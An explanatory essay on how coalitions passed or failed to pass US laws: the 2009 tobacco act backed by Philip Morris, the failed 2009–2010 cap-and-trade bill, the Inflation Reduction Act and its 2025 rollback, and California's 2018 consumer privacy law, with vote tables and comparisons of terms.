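The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over how companies make and market cigarettes and smokeless tobacco. President Barack Obama signed it on 22 June 2009, eleven years after a bill with the same aim failed in the Senate. A broad coalition of health, medical and faith groups won passage of the law. Most of the large cigarette makers opposed it, but the largest, Philip Morris, supported it.

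### The bill that failed in 1998

The FDA first tried to regulate tobacco without new legislation. In 1996 it declared that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it, and issued a rule to keep them from minors. The tobacco companies sued. Meanwhile 41 states were suing the companies for the cost of treating smokers, and in June 1997 the two sides proposed a settlement, which Congress had to approve. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept limited FDA regulation in return for immunity from class-action lawsuits (Redhead and Burrows, *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*, 2008).

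Senator John McCain's bill to carry it out raised the payments to $516 billion and gave the companies less legal protection. The companies turned against it and spent $40 million on advertisements that called it a tax increase. In four weeks of debate, senators added tax relief for married couples, money for anti-drug programmes and a cap on lawyers' fees to the bill, but never debated the FDA provisions. Public health officials liked much of the bill but distrusted those provisions because they expected the industry to challenge every regulation in court.

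On 17 June 1998, 57 senators voted to end debate on the tobacco bill, three fewer than the 60 required. A motion to waive a budget rule then also won a majority but failed, 53–46 in ProPublica's record of the bill, and the bill went back to committee. Only two Democrats voted against ending debate, according to California Healthline's *TOBACCO*, so 40 of the 42 opponents were Republicans. Time reported that Senator Mitch McConnell had told the Republican leader, Trent Lott, that defending tobacco would help the party in close races in Kentucky and North Carolina. The industry was also promising to run advertisements defending Republican senators. The Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill* (1998) quotes a view that blamed "overreaching" by everybody as well as party politics.

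### An alliance with a cigarette company

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a lobbying organisation, led the next attempt. Its closest partners were the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Lung Association. In 2001 the four groups jointly criticised a Republican bill as too weak, and in 2007 they welcomed a stronger one in a joint statement, Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Congress Has Historic Opportunity to Protect Children and Save Lives* (2007). Religious denominations joined through a network called Faith United Against Tobacco. Philip Morris's support made the alliance much broader, because the company wanted to go on selling cigarettes while all these members wanted fewer people to smoke.

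Philip Morris began to rethink its policy in October 1998. McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, traced the change through internal documents that the industry had to release under a later settlement with the states. In March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the FDA had no authority over tobacco under existing law. Philip Morris had won, but it soon announced that it favoured some form of regulation. By June 2001 its chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, had concluded that passing a bill depended on Edward Kennedy, the Democratic senator from Massachusetts. One of Kennedy's aides had reportedly pointed out that the senator could win the health groups' support and oppose any amendments from other Democrats.

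Philip Morris could help win over Republicans. Its lobbyists showed them polls in which FDA regulation mattered to suburban swing voters, especially women. Like Yandle's bootleggers, the company preferred to stay out of sight. Its public relations firm appears to have drafted talking points and an opinion article for Representative Tom Davis, a Republican whose bill the company publicly said it did not back.

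The Campaign and the company began talks in secret in November 2001. The talks broke down in October 2003, and Philip Morris blamed a late demand that the FDA have the power to ban cigarettes. Matthew Myers, the Campaign's president, called that account completely false in *Tobacco Bill Negotiations Failed Due to Loopholes Sought by Tobacco Industry* (2003). Senator Mike DeWine, an Ohio Republican, brought the two sides back together, and in May 2004 both endorsed a compromise bill. The other major cigarette companies opposed it.

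| Date | Vote | Party in control | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | Senate, to end debate: 57–42 | Republican Congress, Democratic president | The bill died |
| July 2004 | Senate, as an amendment to a tax bill: 78–15 | Republican Congress and president | House negotiators rejected it |
| July 2008 | House: 326–102 | Democratic Congress, Republican president | The Senate never took it up |
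| April 2009 | House: 298–112 | Democratic Congress and president | The bill went to the Senate |
| June 2009 | Senate: 79–17 | Democratic Congress and president | The House agreed to the Senate's version, 307–97 |

### Why Philip Morris wanted regulation

Rivals suspected that Philip Morris supported the law to protect its market share. It had about half of the US cigarette market in 2009, while R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard together had about 38 percent. If nobody can advertise much, smokers tend to stay with the brands they know. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation*, written for Congress that May, describes this fear as central to the rivals' opposition. But Philip Morris was already the market leader when it sued the FDA over the 1996 rule, which also restricted advertising. Market share helps to explain why the company had less to fear from regulation than its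 rivals did, but not why it went from opposing regulation to supporting it.

Legal risk explains the timing better. Under the law the FDA used in 1996, a device had to be safe and effective, and cigarettes could never pass that test. Philip Morris argued that the rule would have forced the agency to ban them. Once the Supreme Court had removed that danger, the company could ask for a law written for tobacco, based on the assumption that adults could keep buying cigarettes.

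Philip Morris also cared about lawsuits from smokers. A 1965 law barred states from requiring their own warnings on cigarette packs, and courts had interpreted it as blocking some claims for damages. When a Senate aide drafted language that would have repealed that protection, Scruggs told the aide that the company would do everything in its power to kill the bill.

Reputation is the topic discussed most in the documents. In March 2001 a senior vice president, Steve Parrish, told the board that regulation was part of a plan to have people see Philip Morris as a normal, legitimate company. Its poor image was hurting its share price, its political influence and its employees' morale. In a company poll that month, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of the company fell from 50 to 35 percent when they learned that it supported FDA regulation. UCSF (2005) describes other company research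 in which 63 percent of the public thought such regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe.

In public, the company talked mostly about stability and predictability. It had tested possible explanations on 12 focus groups, which found business motives more plausible than moral ones. Its public statements are therefore weak evidence of what it wanted most, though the business motives may still have been real.

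McDaniel and Malone found that most of the relevant documents dated from 2000 and 2001. The archive then held few from 2003 and none from 2004, when Philip Morris agreed to the compromise, so the documents show more about why the company sought a law than why it accepted this one. They show that it thought some regulation was inevitable and expected milder terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a later Democratic one. Most likely, lawsuits and a bad reputation led the company to seek a deal, and its market position made one easier to accept. Its rivals had similar legal and reputational problems but would have had to compete under the new rules from a weaker position.

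### The price of the deal

The Act bans fruit, sweet and other flavours in cigarettes but exempts menthol, which accounted for more than a quarter of a market worth about $70 billion. Many people saw the exemption as a concession to win Philip Morris's support. More than three-quarters of African American smokers smoked menthol cigarettes, compared with about a quarter of white smokers. In June 2008 seven former US health secretaries, from both parties, urged Congress to ban menthol too. The bill's sponsors replied that the FDA could still ban it under its general powers if it found that a ban would protect public health. The Act also required a scientific advisory committee to study the question.

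The Food and Drug Administration may lower the nicotine in cigarettes but not to zero, and it may not ban cigarettes or require a prescription for them. Before changing what goes into a product, it has to consider whether manufacturers can comply and whether the change would create a black market. Products already on sale in February 2007 did not need the agency's approval.

Philip Morris still lost many of the points on its 2001 list.

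| What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | What the Act did |
|---|---|
| Rules for cigarettes as cigarettes, not as medical devices | Created a separate chapter of law for tobacco |
| No power to ban cigarettes or eliminate nicotine | Denied the FDA both powers |
| No changes that would make cigarettes unappealing to adult smokers | Set no such limit |
| Text-only warnings on a quarter of the pack | Required pictorial warnings on half of the front and back |
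| Freedom to call cigarettes "light" | Banned the word unless the FDA approves the claim |
| Approval of less harmful products based on the benefit to individual smokers | Made the FDA consider the whole population, including people who might start smoking |
| Keep the 1965 limits on state law | Let states restrict advertising, but not set standards for the product or its labels |

The coalition's most valuable gain was the absence of a limit on changes that would make cigarettes unappealing. The health groups had argued in 2001 that companies could use such a clause to fight almost any change to their products, by claiming that a small fall in smoking proved cigarettes had become unpalatable.

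### The critics and the negotiators' reply

In *Compromise or Capitulation?*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) argued that health advocates had made this mistake before. The 1965 law put warnings on cigarette packs but stopped states from regulating cigarette advertising, and the warnings helped the companies defend themselves in court. In 1970 advocates and companies agreed to end cigarette advertisements on television and radio. Broadcasters then no longer had to carry free anti-smoking messages, which had been affecting viewers more than the advertisements did. The paper's counterexample was the ban on smoking on airline flights, which Congress passed in stages from 1988 despite vehement industry opposition.

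They also objected that the negotiators, who had settled the main terms when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power for years, did not reopen them after the Democrats won the 2008 election. In May 2009 an appeals court upheld a ruling that the tobacco companies had violated racketeering law by deceiving the public. Even so, the Act gave the industry three non-voting seats on the scientific committee.

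The coalition had already lost a member over the compromise. In May 2008 the National African American Tobacco Prevention Network withdrew its support, partly because of menthol, and became the first group to leave, according to *NAATPN Withdraws Support for FDA Tobacco Legislation* (2008). Philip Morris may have welcomed such a split. PR Watch's *The Untold Story*, a hostile account of the company's campaign, describes a 1996 planning exercise in which its staff concluded that they should weaken their opponents by dividing them.

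In *FDA legislation* (2007), Myers defended the terms, calling the bill strong and "a major step forward", and pointed out that no national agency regulated how companies made or sold cigarettes. The companies had used that freedom to manipulate nicotine levels and mislead smokers. Even a critic, the public health physician Joel Nitzkin, told Democracy Now! that the advocates had believed they could not get a bill through Congress without Philip Morris's endorsement.

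The disagreement depends largely on whether they were right about that. The airline ban is an imperfect guide, because it did not regulate how companies made cigarettes. The 79 votes in the Senate suggest that the 2009 bill could have included a ban on menthol, lost some supporters, and still passed. But those senators were voting for a bill that the largest cigarette maker supported, and nobody knows how many would have stayed if that company had joined its rivals in opposing it.

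### What changed between 1998 and 2009

Support in the Senate rose from 57 votes in 1998 to 78 in 2004. Republicans controlled the chamber in both years, so a change of party control cannot explain the rise. By 2004 Philip Morris had changed sides and the health groups were supporting the FDA provisions. The bill also no longer included the $516 billion in payments that the industry had attacked as a tax. These changes happened together, so it is impossible to tell from the votes how much each one mattered. The 2004 vote may slightly overstate support, since some senators could have voted for the amendment expecting House negotiators to remove it.

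The agreement changed little after 2004, but control of the veto points shifted. Sponsors introduced a bill in 2007 that was nearly identical to the 2004 version, with the same main supporters and the same company behind it. Democrats had taken over both chambers that January, which American Medical News (2007) reported as a reason for supporters' optimism, along with growing public agreement on the need for controls. The House passed the bill in 2008, but the Bush administration strongly opposed it and the Senate did not vote on it. The Obama administration supported it in 2009, and it became law about five months after the inauguration.

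The deal probably created the large majority, and the elections then removed the people who had been able to block the law. A broad coalition of health groups was not enough on its own, since many of the same groups had wanted strong regulation in 1998 and did not get it.

Splitting an industry can work when a law would cost some firms much less than others. In 1998 the cigarette companies jointly paid for a campaign against the McCain bill. By 2009 the largest firm was lobbying for the new bill, so a legislator who wanted to side with the industry had to choose which part of it to support. The coalition made concessions to win that firm's support, with no guarantee that the firm would support strict enforcement later. Advocates face a similar choice when an AI developer endorses a bill that its competitors oppose.

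### How the law has worked

The Act is still in force, but tobacco companies have fought the FDA over many of its decisions. The agency chose nine pictorial warnings in 2011, and an appeals court struck them down the next year after cigarette makers argued that the warnings violated free speech. The FDA finished a new set in 2020. Manufacturers sued again, and in December 2022 they won yet another postponement, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*.

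The FDA has most visibly used its power to approve new products. In 2016 it extended its authority to e-cigarettes, and it later refused to authorise more than a million flavoured ones. In May 2026 it authorised fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes for the first time, after reports that President Donald Trump had pressed its commissioner to do so (HealthDay, *FDA Authorizes Fruit-Flavored Vapes for Adults*, 2026). That month the Campaign also objected to new guidance that lets companies sell products while their applications are pending. Richardson (2026) called the guidance "a gift to Big Tobacco" in *New FDA Guidance Gives the Tobacco Industry a Free Pass*.

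In August an appeals court overturned the FDA's refusals to approve more than 1.2 million flavoured vaping products. *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the court found the agency had unlawfully imposed a standard amounting to a ban. In September the FDA announced that it would consider changing its approval rules. Congress gave the agency these powers, but how much they restrict the industry depends on who runs the agency and what the courts allow.

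Menthol cigarettes remain legal under federal law. In 2022 the FDA proposed to ban them, using the general powers that the law's sponsors had pointed to in 2009, and received 175,000 comments in three months. The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026) describes a Rutgers University study that found 97 percent of the comments were form letters against the ban. Nearly half of the letters used the same language as campaigns run by Reynolds or by Altria, Philip Morris's parent company. The Biden administration shelved the proposal. Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Authorizes Three Juul2 Products* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the FDA authorised a new menthol e-cigarette pod because it judged that the pod's benefits for adult smokers outweighed its potential appeal to young people.

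## The failed US climate bill of 2009–2010

Philip Morris's support helped the health groups pass the tobacco law. Environmental groups tried the same approach on a larger scale with climate change. They agreed on the outline of a bill with more than two dozen big companies, including several of the country's largest polluters. The House of Representatives passed a version of the bill in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

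### The U.S. Climate Action Partnership

The companies and environmental groups agreed on a system called cap and trade. The government limits total emissions of greenhouse gases, issues permits that add up to the limit, and lowers the limit over time. Companies can trade the permits, and much of the bargaining was about whether companies would have to buy them from the government or get them free. At $15 a tonne, a utility that emits 10 million tonnes a year would pay $150 million a year if it had to buy every permit, and nothing if the government gave them away. Even with free permits, the utility would have a reason to cut emissions, because it could sell any permits it did not need.

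Congress had used cap and trade against acid rain in 1990, with the support of a Republican president, and the law cut sulphur pollution for far less than the predicted cost. Fred Krupp, the head of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), worked on that law with Jim Rogers, an electricity executive. *The Too Polite Revolution* (Bartosiewicz and Miley, 2013) traces the climate alliance to talks that Krupp began in 2004 with the World Resources Institute and the chief executive of General Electric. The two journalists interviewed more than 75 people. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which had supported a rival bill, commissioned their account but gave them full editorial freedom.

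The U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) launched publicly in January 2007. Its first corporate members had a combined market value of more than $750 billion, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Major Businesses and Environmental Leaders Unite to Call for Swift Action* (2007). Two years later it had 26 companies and five environmental groups: EDF, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the Pew Center on Global Climate Change, the World Resources Institute and the Nature Conservancy.

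Some of the companies expected to make money from a cap. General Electric was the country's largest maker of wind turbines, and DuPont made 14 of the products used in them. The mining company Rio Tinto had invested in storing carbon dioxide underground. Others mainly wanted to limit their losses. Duke Energy, which Rogers now ran, operated 20 coal-burning power plants and wanted free permits for them.

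Nearly all of them expected regulation, particularly after the Supreme Court ruled in April 2007 that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate greenhouse gases. They preferred a single law to EPA rules that might change with each president. The head of ConocoPhillips also said he did not want 50 different state programmes.

The environmental groups wanted a legal limit on carbon emissions but had lost Senate votes on one in 2003 and 2005. They hoped companies could persuade Republicans and coal-state Democrats, whom the groups could not persuade on their own.

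USCAP required consensus, and its members took two years to agree on a detailed plan. NRDC's *Business and Environmental Leaders Release Landmark Blueprint for Climate Protection Legislation* (2009) sets out the main terms. Emissions would fall 80 percent below 2005 levels by 2050. Companies could meet part of their obligation with offsets (payments for emission cuts elsewhere), and many would get free permits at first.

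USCAP was therefore a broad coalition with wide-ranging demands, but it included no leading wind or solar company, no union and no local group. USCAP acknowledged in its own summary, on the website of C2ES (formerly the Pew Center), that it did not include all stakeholders. The National Wildlife Federation left before the plan came out because it thought the terms were too weak.

### Concessions and the House vote

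Representative Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, wrote the bill with Edward Markey of Massachusetts. Waxman had just become chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. When Krupp came to discuss USCAP's plan, Waxman urged him to ask for deeper emissions cuts. Krupp said the companies would be flexible about the cuts if they got free permits, and Waxman was reportedly surprised to hear an environmentalist make industry's argument.

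Waxman and Markey's draft of March 2009 called for cutting emissions 20 percent from 2005 levels by 2020 and left open who would get the emission permits. Waxman then negotiated with individual companies and with Democrats from coal states. By the time the committee approved the bill in May, the 2020 target was 17 percent and the government would give away 85 percent of the permits, most of them to electric utilities. It would auction the other 15 percent and use the money to help low- and middle-income families with energy bills. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had cautiously praised the draft but opposed the committee's version.

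President Obama spent much of a White House picnic on 25 June talking to undecided House members one at a time. The next day the House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. The bill would have failed if four supporters had switched sides, so it had little of the spare support recommended in the models of oversized coalitions.

| Date | Vote on a cap-and-trade bill | Result |
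|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | Senate: 43–55 | Failed |
| 2005 | Senate: 38–60 | Failed |
| 2008 | Senate, to end debate: 48–36 | Failed, because it needed 60 |
| May 2009 | House committee: 33–25 | Passed |
| June 2009 | House: 219–212 | Passed |
| November 2009 | Senate committee: 11–1, with Republicans boycotting | Passed, but went no further |
| July 2010 | None | Senate Democrats gave up |

The concessions did not keep USCAP together. Caterpillar withdrew its support on the day of the House vote, and ConocoPhillips opposed the bill because it wanted more permits for oil refiners. Both left the partnership in February 2010, along with BP. Many of the companies that stayed also belonged to the US Chamber of Commerce or other trade associations that were fighting climate legislation.

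### The Senate

Democrats and their allies held exactly 60 Senate seats for part of 2009, but several of those senators came from states that depended on coal. In October, John Kerry, a Democrat, Joe Lieberman, an independent, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, began writing a bill that offered Republicans more nuclear power, natural gas and offshore drilling in return for a cap on emissions. After Scott Brown, a Republican, won a special election in Massachusetts in January 2010, the bill needed at least one Republican vote even if every Democrat supported it.

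On 20 April a BP drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, which made offshore drilling much harder to offer as a concession. Two days later Harry Reid, the majority leader, put immigration ahead of climate, and Graham withdrew. Kerry and Lieberman could not find another Republican. On 22 July Senate Democrats announced that they would not take up a climate bill before the summer recess, which ended the effort.

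The opponents spent far more on lobbying. Bartosiewicz and Miley report that the oil and gas industry spent a record $175 million on it in 2009, while environmental groups had spent about $19 million the year before. These totals cover lobbying on every issue, and the industry's figure includes spending by companies that belonged to USCAP.

The difference in public campaigning was probably smaller. Fossil fuel companies spent $76 million on negative advertising in the first four months of 2009. The bill's supporters spent at least $100 million on the Senate campaign, according to the head of Clean Energy Works, which environmental groups set up to run that campaign. But he started work only after the House had voted, when protesters were already confronting members of Congress at public meetings.

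### Skocpol's diagnosis

The best-known explanation of the failure comes from the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol. Her *Naming the Problem* (2013) compared the climate campaign with the one for the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that Obama signed in March 2010. Both campaigns faced the same Congress, a deep recession and well-funded opponents.

Skocpol's explanation begins with USCAP's untested assumption that its corporate members would bring in Republican votes. The bill needed those votes because everybody knew that some coal- and oil-state Democrats would vote no. USCAP also expected Congress to adopt most of a bargain that companies and environmental groups had already struck. Skocpol argues that a governing party can pass such a deal in a parliamentary system. Members of Congress, however, answer to their own states and districts and insist on writing their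 own terms.

The bargaining was also unequal. A company could negotiate for favourable terms inside USCAP while its trade association tried to defeat the bill. The environmental groups had no alternative plan and needed an agreement more than the companies did, so they kept making concessions.

Skocpol also notes that health reformers had organised support outside Washington through Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community organisations. It had $47 million and a plan for all 50 states, with a lead organisation in each under contract to hold events and lobby. Each group on its steering committee had to assign two staff members to the campaign and contribute at least $500,000 in money and other resources, though smaller groups could give less cash.

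Climate donors spent more than this, but mainly on policy experts, negotiations and advertising. The advertisements promised "green jobs" in general terms, while opponents told families that the bill would cost them up to $3,100 a year. In a May 2009 poll, only 24 percent of Americans could say that cap and trade had to do with the environment.

She thinks the difference mattered most after Brown's election, when both bills were close to collapse. Local groups in the health coalition pressed Democrats to pass the health bill, even though they had to give up the government-run insurance plan the coalition had campaigned for. The climate bill had no comparable network behind it, and environmental groups disagreed about whether the Senate's version was worth passing.

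Finally, Skocpol argues that USCAP missed a change in the Republican Party that had begun long before 2009. The League of Conservation Voters scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 on their environmental votes. The gap between the parties' average scores was 29 points in 1990, 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. Republican voters moved much less than Republican legislators did until about 2007, when conservative television and radio began attacking climate science much more often. By then John McCain was voting with his party's leaders on environmental issues, though environmentalists still counted him as an ally because he had sponsored earlier cap-and-trade bills.

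The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that appeared in early 2009, made compromise politically dangerous for Republicans. Mike Castle of Delaware, one of the eight House Republicans who had voted for the climate bill, lost a Senate primary to a Tea Party candidate in 2010.

Skocpol recommended building organisations in the states and asking for something ordinary people could see. The rival bill from Senators Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins came closer to the second recommendation. It would have auctioned all the permits and returned most of the money to the public, about $1,100 a year on average for a family of four. It was 39 pages long, compared with more than 1,400 for the House bill. But the main environmental groups opposed it as a distraction, and it never gained much support in the Senate either.

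### The replies

Some of her critics defended USCAP. Eric Pooley of EDF, in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*, replied that nobody had meant USCAP to be the only force behind the bill and that it was the biggest reason the House passed it. No economy-wide cap had passed either chamber before. But Democrats had gained seats in 2008 and had just made Waxman committee chair, so the House might have passed a bill without USCAP. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* adds that many others failed to foresee the Tea Party.

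Others blamed the recession. Unemployment was 7.2 percent when Obama took office and soon rose to around 9 percent, which made it easier to attack the bill as an energy tax and made USCAP's companies less enthusiastic. Skocpol answers that the House passed the climate bill during the recession and both chambers passed the health bill. But the recession may well have hurt the climate bill more than the health bill, because people who fear losing their jobs are more attracted to insurance that does not depend on a job and less willing to accept higher energy prices.

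The Senate's 60-vote requirement is a stronger explanation. Mother Jones' *Is Cap and Trade To Blame* argues that the bill failed mainly for structural reasons such as this one, and that a different climate policy would have done no better. The blogger Joe Romm insisted that the bill had 51 votes and that Obama could have avoided the 60-vote rule through budget reconciliation.

According to Pooley's book on the campaign, Reid suggested using reconciliation for climate legislation in March 2009, and Krupp and Rogers talked him out of it. The Senate might have refused anyway. Skocpol, in *Learning from the cap and trade debate*, notes that in April more than two dozen Democrats joined Republicans in voting to rule it out. Some of these Democrats evidently did not want to cast the deciding votes on a carbon cap.

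Supporters of the bill also complained that Obama had put health care first. His chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, reportedly told environmental leaders that the climate bill's prospects depended on how the health bill turned out. Barbara Boxer, who chaired the Senate's environment committee, put off her climate bill in July 2009 because of the health bill. In his reply on Grist, Romm gave Obama's team and the environmental groups a combined 5 percent of the blame, most of it to Obama. Skocpol notes that the climate bill moved faster than the health bill in 2009 and that Obama lobbied hard for it in the House. She doubts that he could have won over Republican senators whom Krupp and others had courted for years.

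It is harder for Skocpol to show that a grassroots campaign could have won the missing votes. Michael Grunwald, writing in Time, rejected her claim that an outside movement had passed the health law. Senate insiders she interviewed had also dismissed the health coalition's efforts, though they may have had reasons to play those efforts down.

Even if the coalition made the difference, it did so by pressing Democrats, most of whom already wanted a health law. After January 2010 the climate bill needed a Republican vote. By Skocpol's account, Republican senators feared conservative primary voters, and a network of unions and liberal community groups had little influence over them. Such a network might have helped persuade coal-state Democrats, or changed who held the seats over several elections. Skocpol did not expect another good opportunity until about 2017. Her evidence explains well why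 the inside bargain failed, but gives much less reason to think her alternative would have succeeded in 2010.

### The Inflation Reduction Act

Congress finally passed a climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. It offered roughly $370 billion over ten years for clean energy, mostly as tax credits for companies that built wind farms, solar plants and battery factories and for people who bought electric cars. It did not cap or price carbon dioxide, but it did charge oil and gas companies a fee for leaking methane. Other parts of the law lowered drug prices and raised taxes on large corporations.

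Cap and trade would have imposed concentrated costs on polluters, whereas taxpayers covered the cost of the tax credits, an example of what Wilson called client politics. The law also had different supporters. Wind and solar companies, which had not been part of USCAP, stood to gain the most. Unions had a direct stake because most projects earned a credit five times larger if they paid standard local wages and trained apprentices. Environmental groups and many electric utilities also supported the law. Drug companies and the Chamber of Commerce fought it, mainly over drug prices and taxes.

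Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 through reconciliation, so they needed only 50 senators and the vice president. No Republican voted for the law, which passed 51–50 in the Senate and 220–207 in the House. Joe Manchin, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, could therefore block it. He had rejected a larger bill in December 2021, but the following summer he privately negotiated a smaller one with the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Among other things, Manchin got a requirement that the government offer land for oil and gas drilling before it could approve new wind and solar projects on federal land.

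This was also an insider bargain, but Schumer was negotiating with Manchin, whose vote he needed, whereas USCAP had negotiated with companies in the hope that they would win senators' support. Skocpol had written that a climate law would require a Democratic majority and a way around the 60-vote threshold, and in 2022 Democrats had both. It is much less clear whether the organised local pressure she recommended had any effect on Manchin.

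### What survived in 2025

Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2024 and used reconciliation to undo much of the law. The House passed their bill 218–214 and the Senate 51–50, and President Trump signed it on 4 July 2025.

| The 2022 law | After July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Up to $7,500 for buyers of new electric cars | Ended on 30 September 2025 |
| 30 percent of the cost of home solar panels | Ended on 31 December 2025 |
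| Credits for wind and solar farms until at least 2032 | Only for projects begun by 4 July 2026 or running by the end of 2027 |
| Credits for new nuclear, geothermal and battery storage projects | Full credit for projects begun by the end of 2033, with new limits on ties to China |
| Credit for capturing carbon dioxide | Continues, with higher payments for some uses |
| Fee on methane leaks | Postponed until 2034 |

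Many supporters had expected the spending to protect the law, since most of the new factory investment was going to Republican-held districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the energy credits. Nearly all of them later voted for the bill that cut the credits. The bill also extended Trump's first-term tax cuts, and voting no would have meant opposing the president on his main piece of legislation.

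The law's beneficiaries won some changes. Republican senators from Alaska and Iowa pressed for easier terms for wind and solar, and the final text gave developers an extra year to start building. Nuclear, geothermal and carbon capture companies, which had more Republican support, kept most of what they had. Households lost their credits first, as Olson would have predicted for a large, unorganised group. However, carmakers were organised and also failed to keep the credit for electric cars.

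These results suggest that a coalition can protect a law only as far as its members can influence whoever has the power to block a repeal at the time. Financial benefits in the right districts were not enough when the party in power had other priorities. But a law passed by one party alone can survive. The Affordable Care Act also became law without a Republican vote, and when Republicans tried to repeal part of it in 2017, three of their senators voted no and the attempt failed 49–51. By then millions of people had insurance through the law, and hospitals, doctors and patients' groups were lobbying to keep it.

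## California's consumer privacy law of 2018

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets Californians find out what personal information a company holds about them, have it deleted, and forbid the company to sell it. The legislature passed it with no votes against on 28 June 2018, about a week after taking up the subject in earnest. The law began with three private citizens, one of them rich, whereas the climate bill had dozens of companies and environmental groups behind it. Most of the technology and telecommunications industry opposed the three. They had written a stricter law and collected enough signatures to put it on the ballot, and they offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed an acceptable substitute.

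### Getting on the ballot

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had stepped back from full-time work in 2013 and wanted a new project. American Banker's *Bankroller of California privacy law warns opponents will gut it* traces his choice of privacy to a party where a Google engineer told him that people would be "freaked out" if they knew how much technology companies knew about them. He passed over climate change and education reform because they seemed too hard or already had experts working on them. He began drafting a ballot measure with Rick Arney of the lending company LendingClub, and Mary Stone Ross joined them. After they filed a first draft, several people pointed out technical problems, so Mactaggart brought in the technologist Ashkan Soltani, who described the work in an interview with The Markup.

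Few others would pay for the campaign. Mactaggart had spent $1.7 million when the signature drive was under way, according to Social Science Research Council's *Facebook—Even as it Apologizes for Scandal—Funds Campaign*, and KPBS (2018) put his eventual spending in the millions. Because one person was willing to pay nearly all of the cost, Olson's free-rider problem did not arise. In May 2018 the campaign filed about 625,000 signatures. It needed 365,880 valid ones (BakerHostetler, 2018).

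Google, Facebook, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon had each given $200,000 to fight the measure. Then in March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on more than 50 million Facebook users. Facebook left the opposition campaign in April, on the day its chief executive finished testifying to Congress, Governing reported. But it kept working against the measure, and its lobbyist was still joining strategy calls in June, according to emails obtained for *Google and Facebook Are Quietly Fighting California's Privacy Rights Initiative, Emails Reveal* (Fang, 2018).

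### The bargain

CalMatters' *How did California's new law come about?* recounts that legislators gave in to technology companies in 2017 and let a privacy bill stall. In June 2018, Assemblymember Ed Chau and State Senator Robert Hertzberg rewrote a 2017 bill, AB 375, as a substitute for the ballot measure.

| Date in 2018 | Step |
|---|---|
| By 22 June | Mactaggart agrees to withdraw the measure if AB 375 becomes law by 28 June, the last day he can do so |
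| 25 June | The measure officially qualifies for the ballot; industry lobbyists meet Hertzberg, legislative leaders and the governor's office |
| 26 June | The Senate Judiciary Committee approves AB 375 by 5–0 |
| 28 June | The Senate passes it 36–0 and the Assembly 73–0; Governor Jerry Brown signs it; Mactaggart withdraws the measure |

The two sides did not have to trust each other, because Mactaggart would not withdraw his ballot initiative until Brown had signed AB 375, and the bill would take effect only if he withdrew it.

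If the talks failed, Mactaggart could put his proposal to the voters. The companies wanted to avoid a vote they might lose, Fang reported. But the opposing campaign might have spent more than $100 million, and Mactaggart, who had put in his own money, had found it hard to raise any from others.

The companies could instead have paid for a campaign against the ballot measure, but California requires political advertisements to name their largest donors, and Google and Amazon did not want their names on attacks on privacy so soon after the Facebook scandal. If they lost, the measure would also be hard to change. Government Technology's *Major California Privacy Legislation and Ballot Measure Race Toward Looming Deadline* explained that amending it would have taken 70 percent of both chambers, whereas a simple majority could amend a law passed by the legislature. The industry's lobbyists therefore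 testified that they opposed AB 375 but preferred it to the ballot measure.

Legislators could have killed the bill in committee, but voters would then have been free to adopt a stricter law that the legislature could hardly change. The committee's chair, Hannah-Beth Jackson, conceded that the legislature had brought this on itself by failing to act sooner.

Some invented figures show why both sides could prefer a deal. Suppose the measure has a 60 percent chance of passing and would cost the companies $1 billion if it did, while fighting it would cost them $100 million. Going to the ballot would then cost them $700 million on average. If a statute's cost is proportional to its strength, they should accept one up to 70 percent as strong as the measure. Mactaggart has only a 60 percent chance of getting the whole measure, so he should accept a statute more than 60 percent as strong, or slightly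 weaker if he counts his campaign spending. Both sides would therefore prefer a statute between 60 and 70 percent as strong as the measure to a ballot fight.

If the measure had only a 20 percent chance of passing, the companies would accept a law at most 30 percent as strong. Without the signatures, it would have no chance, and the companies would have no reason to offer anything. The privacy bill was in roughly that position in 2017.

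### What Mactaggart gave up

The Legislative Analyst's Office's analysis of the measure, *A.G. File No. 2017-039* (2017), and the statute, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, differ most on who could sue.

| | Ballot measure | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who could sue | Any consumer whose rights a business violated, without proving harm | Only victims of certain data breaches |
| Damages | At least $1,000 per violation, and up to $3,000 or more if it was wilful | $100 to $750 per incident, or actual losses if greater |
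| Public enforcement | The attorney general, local prosecutors and, if the attorney general declined, whistleblowers | The attorney general only, after giving the business 30 days to fix the problem |
| Charging more to people who opt out of sales | Banned | Allowed if the difference reflects the value of their data |
| Giving data to another business free | Counted as a sale | Not a sale unless the business gets something of value |
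| Businesses covered | Revenue of $50 million, or sells data on 100,000 consumers or devices a year | Revenue above $25 million, or handles data on 50,000 |

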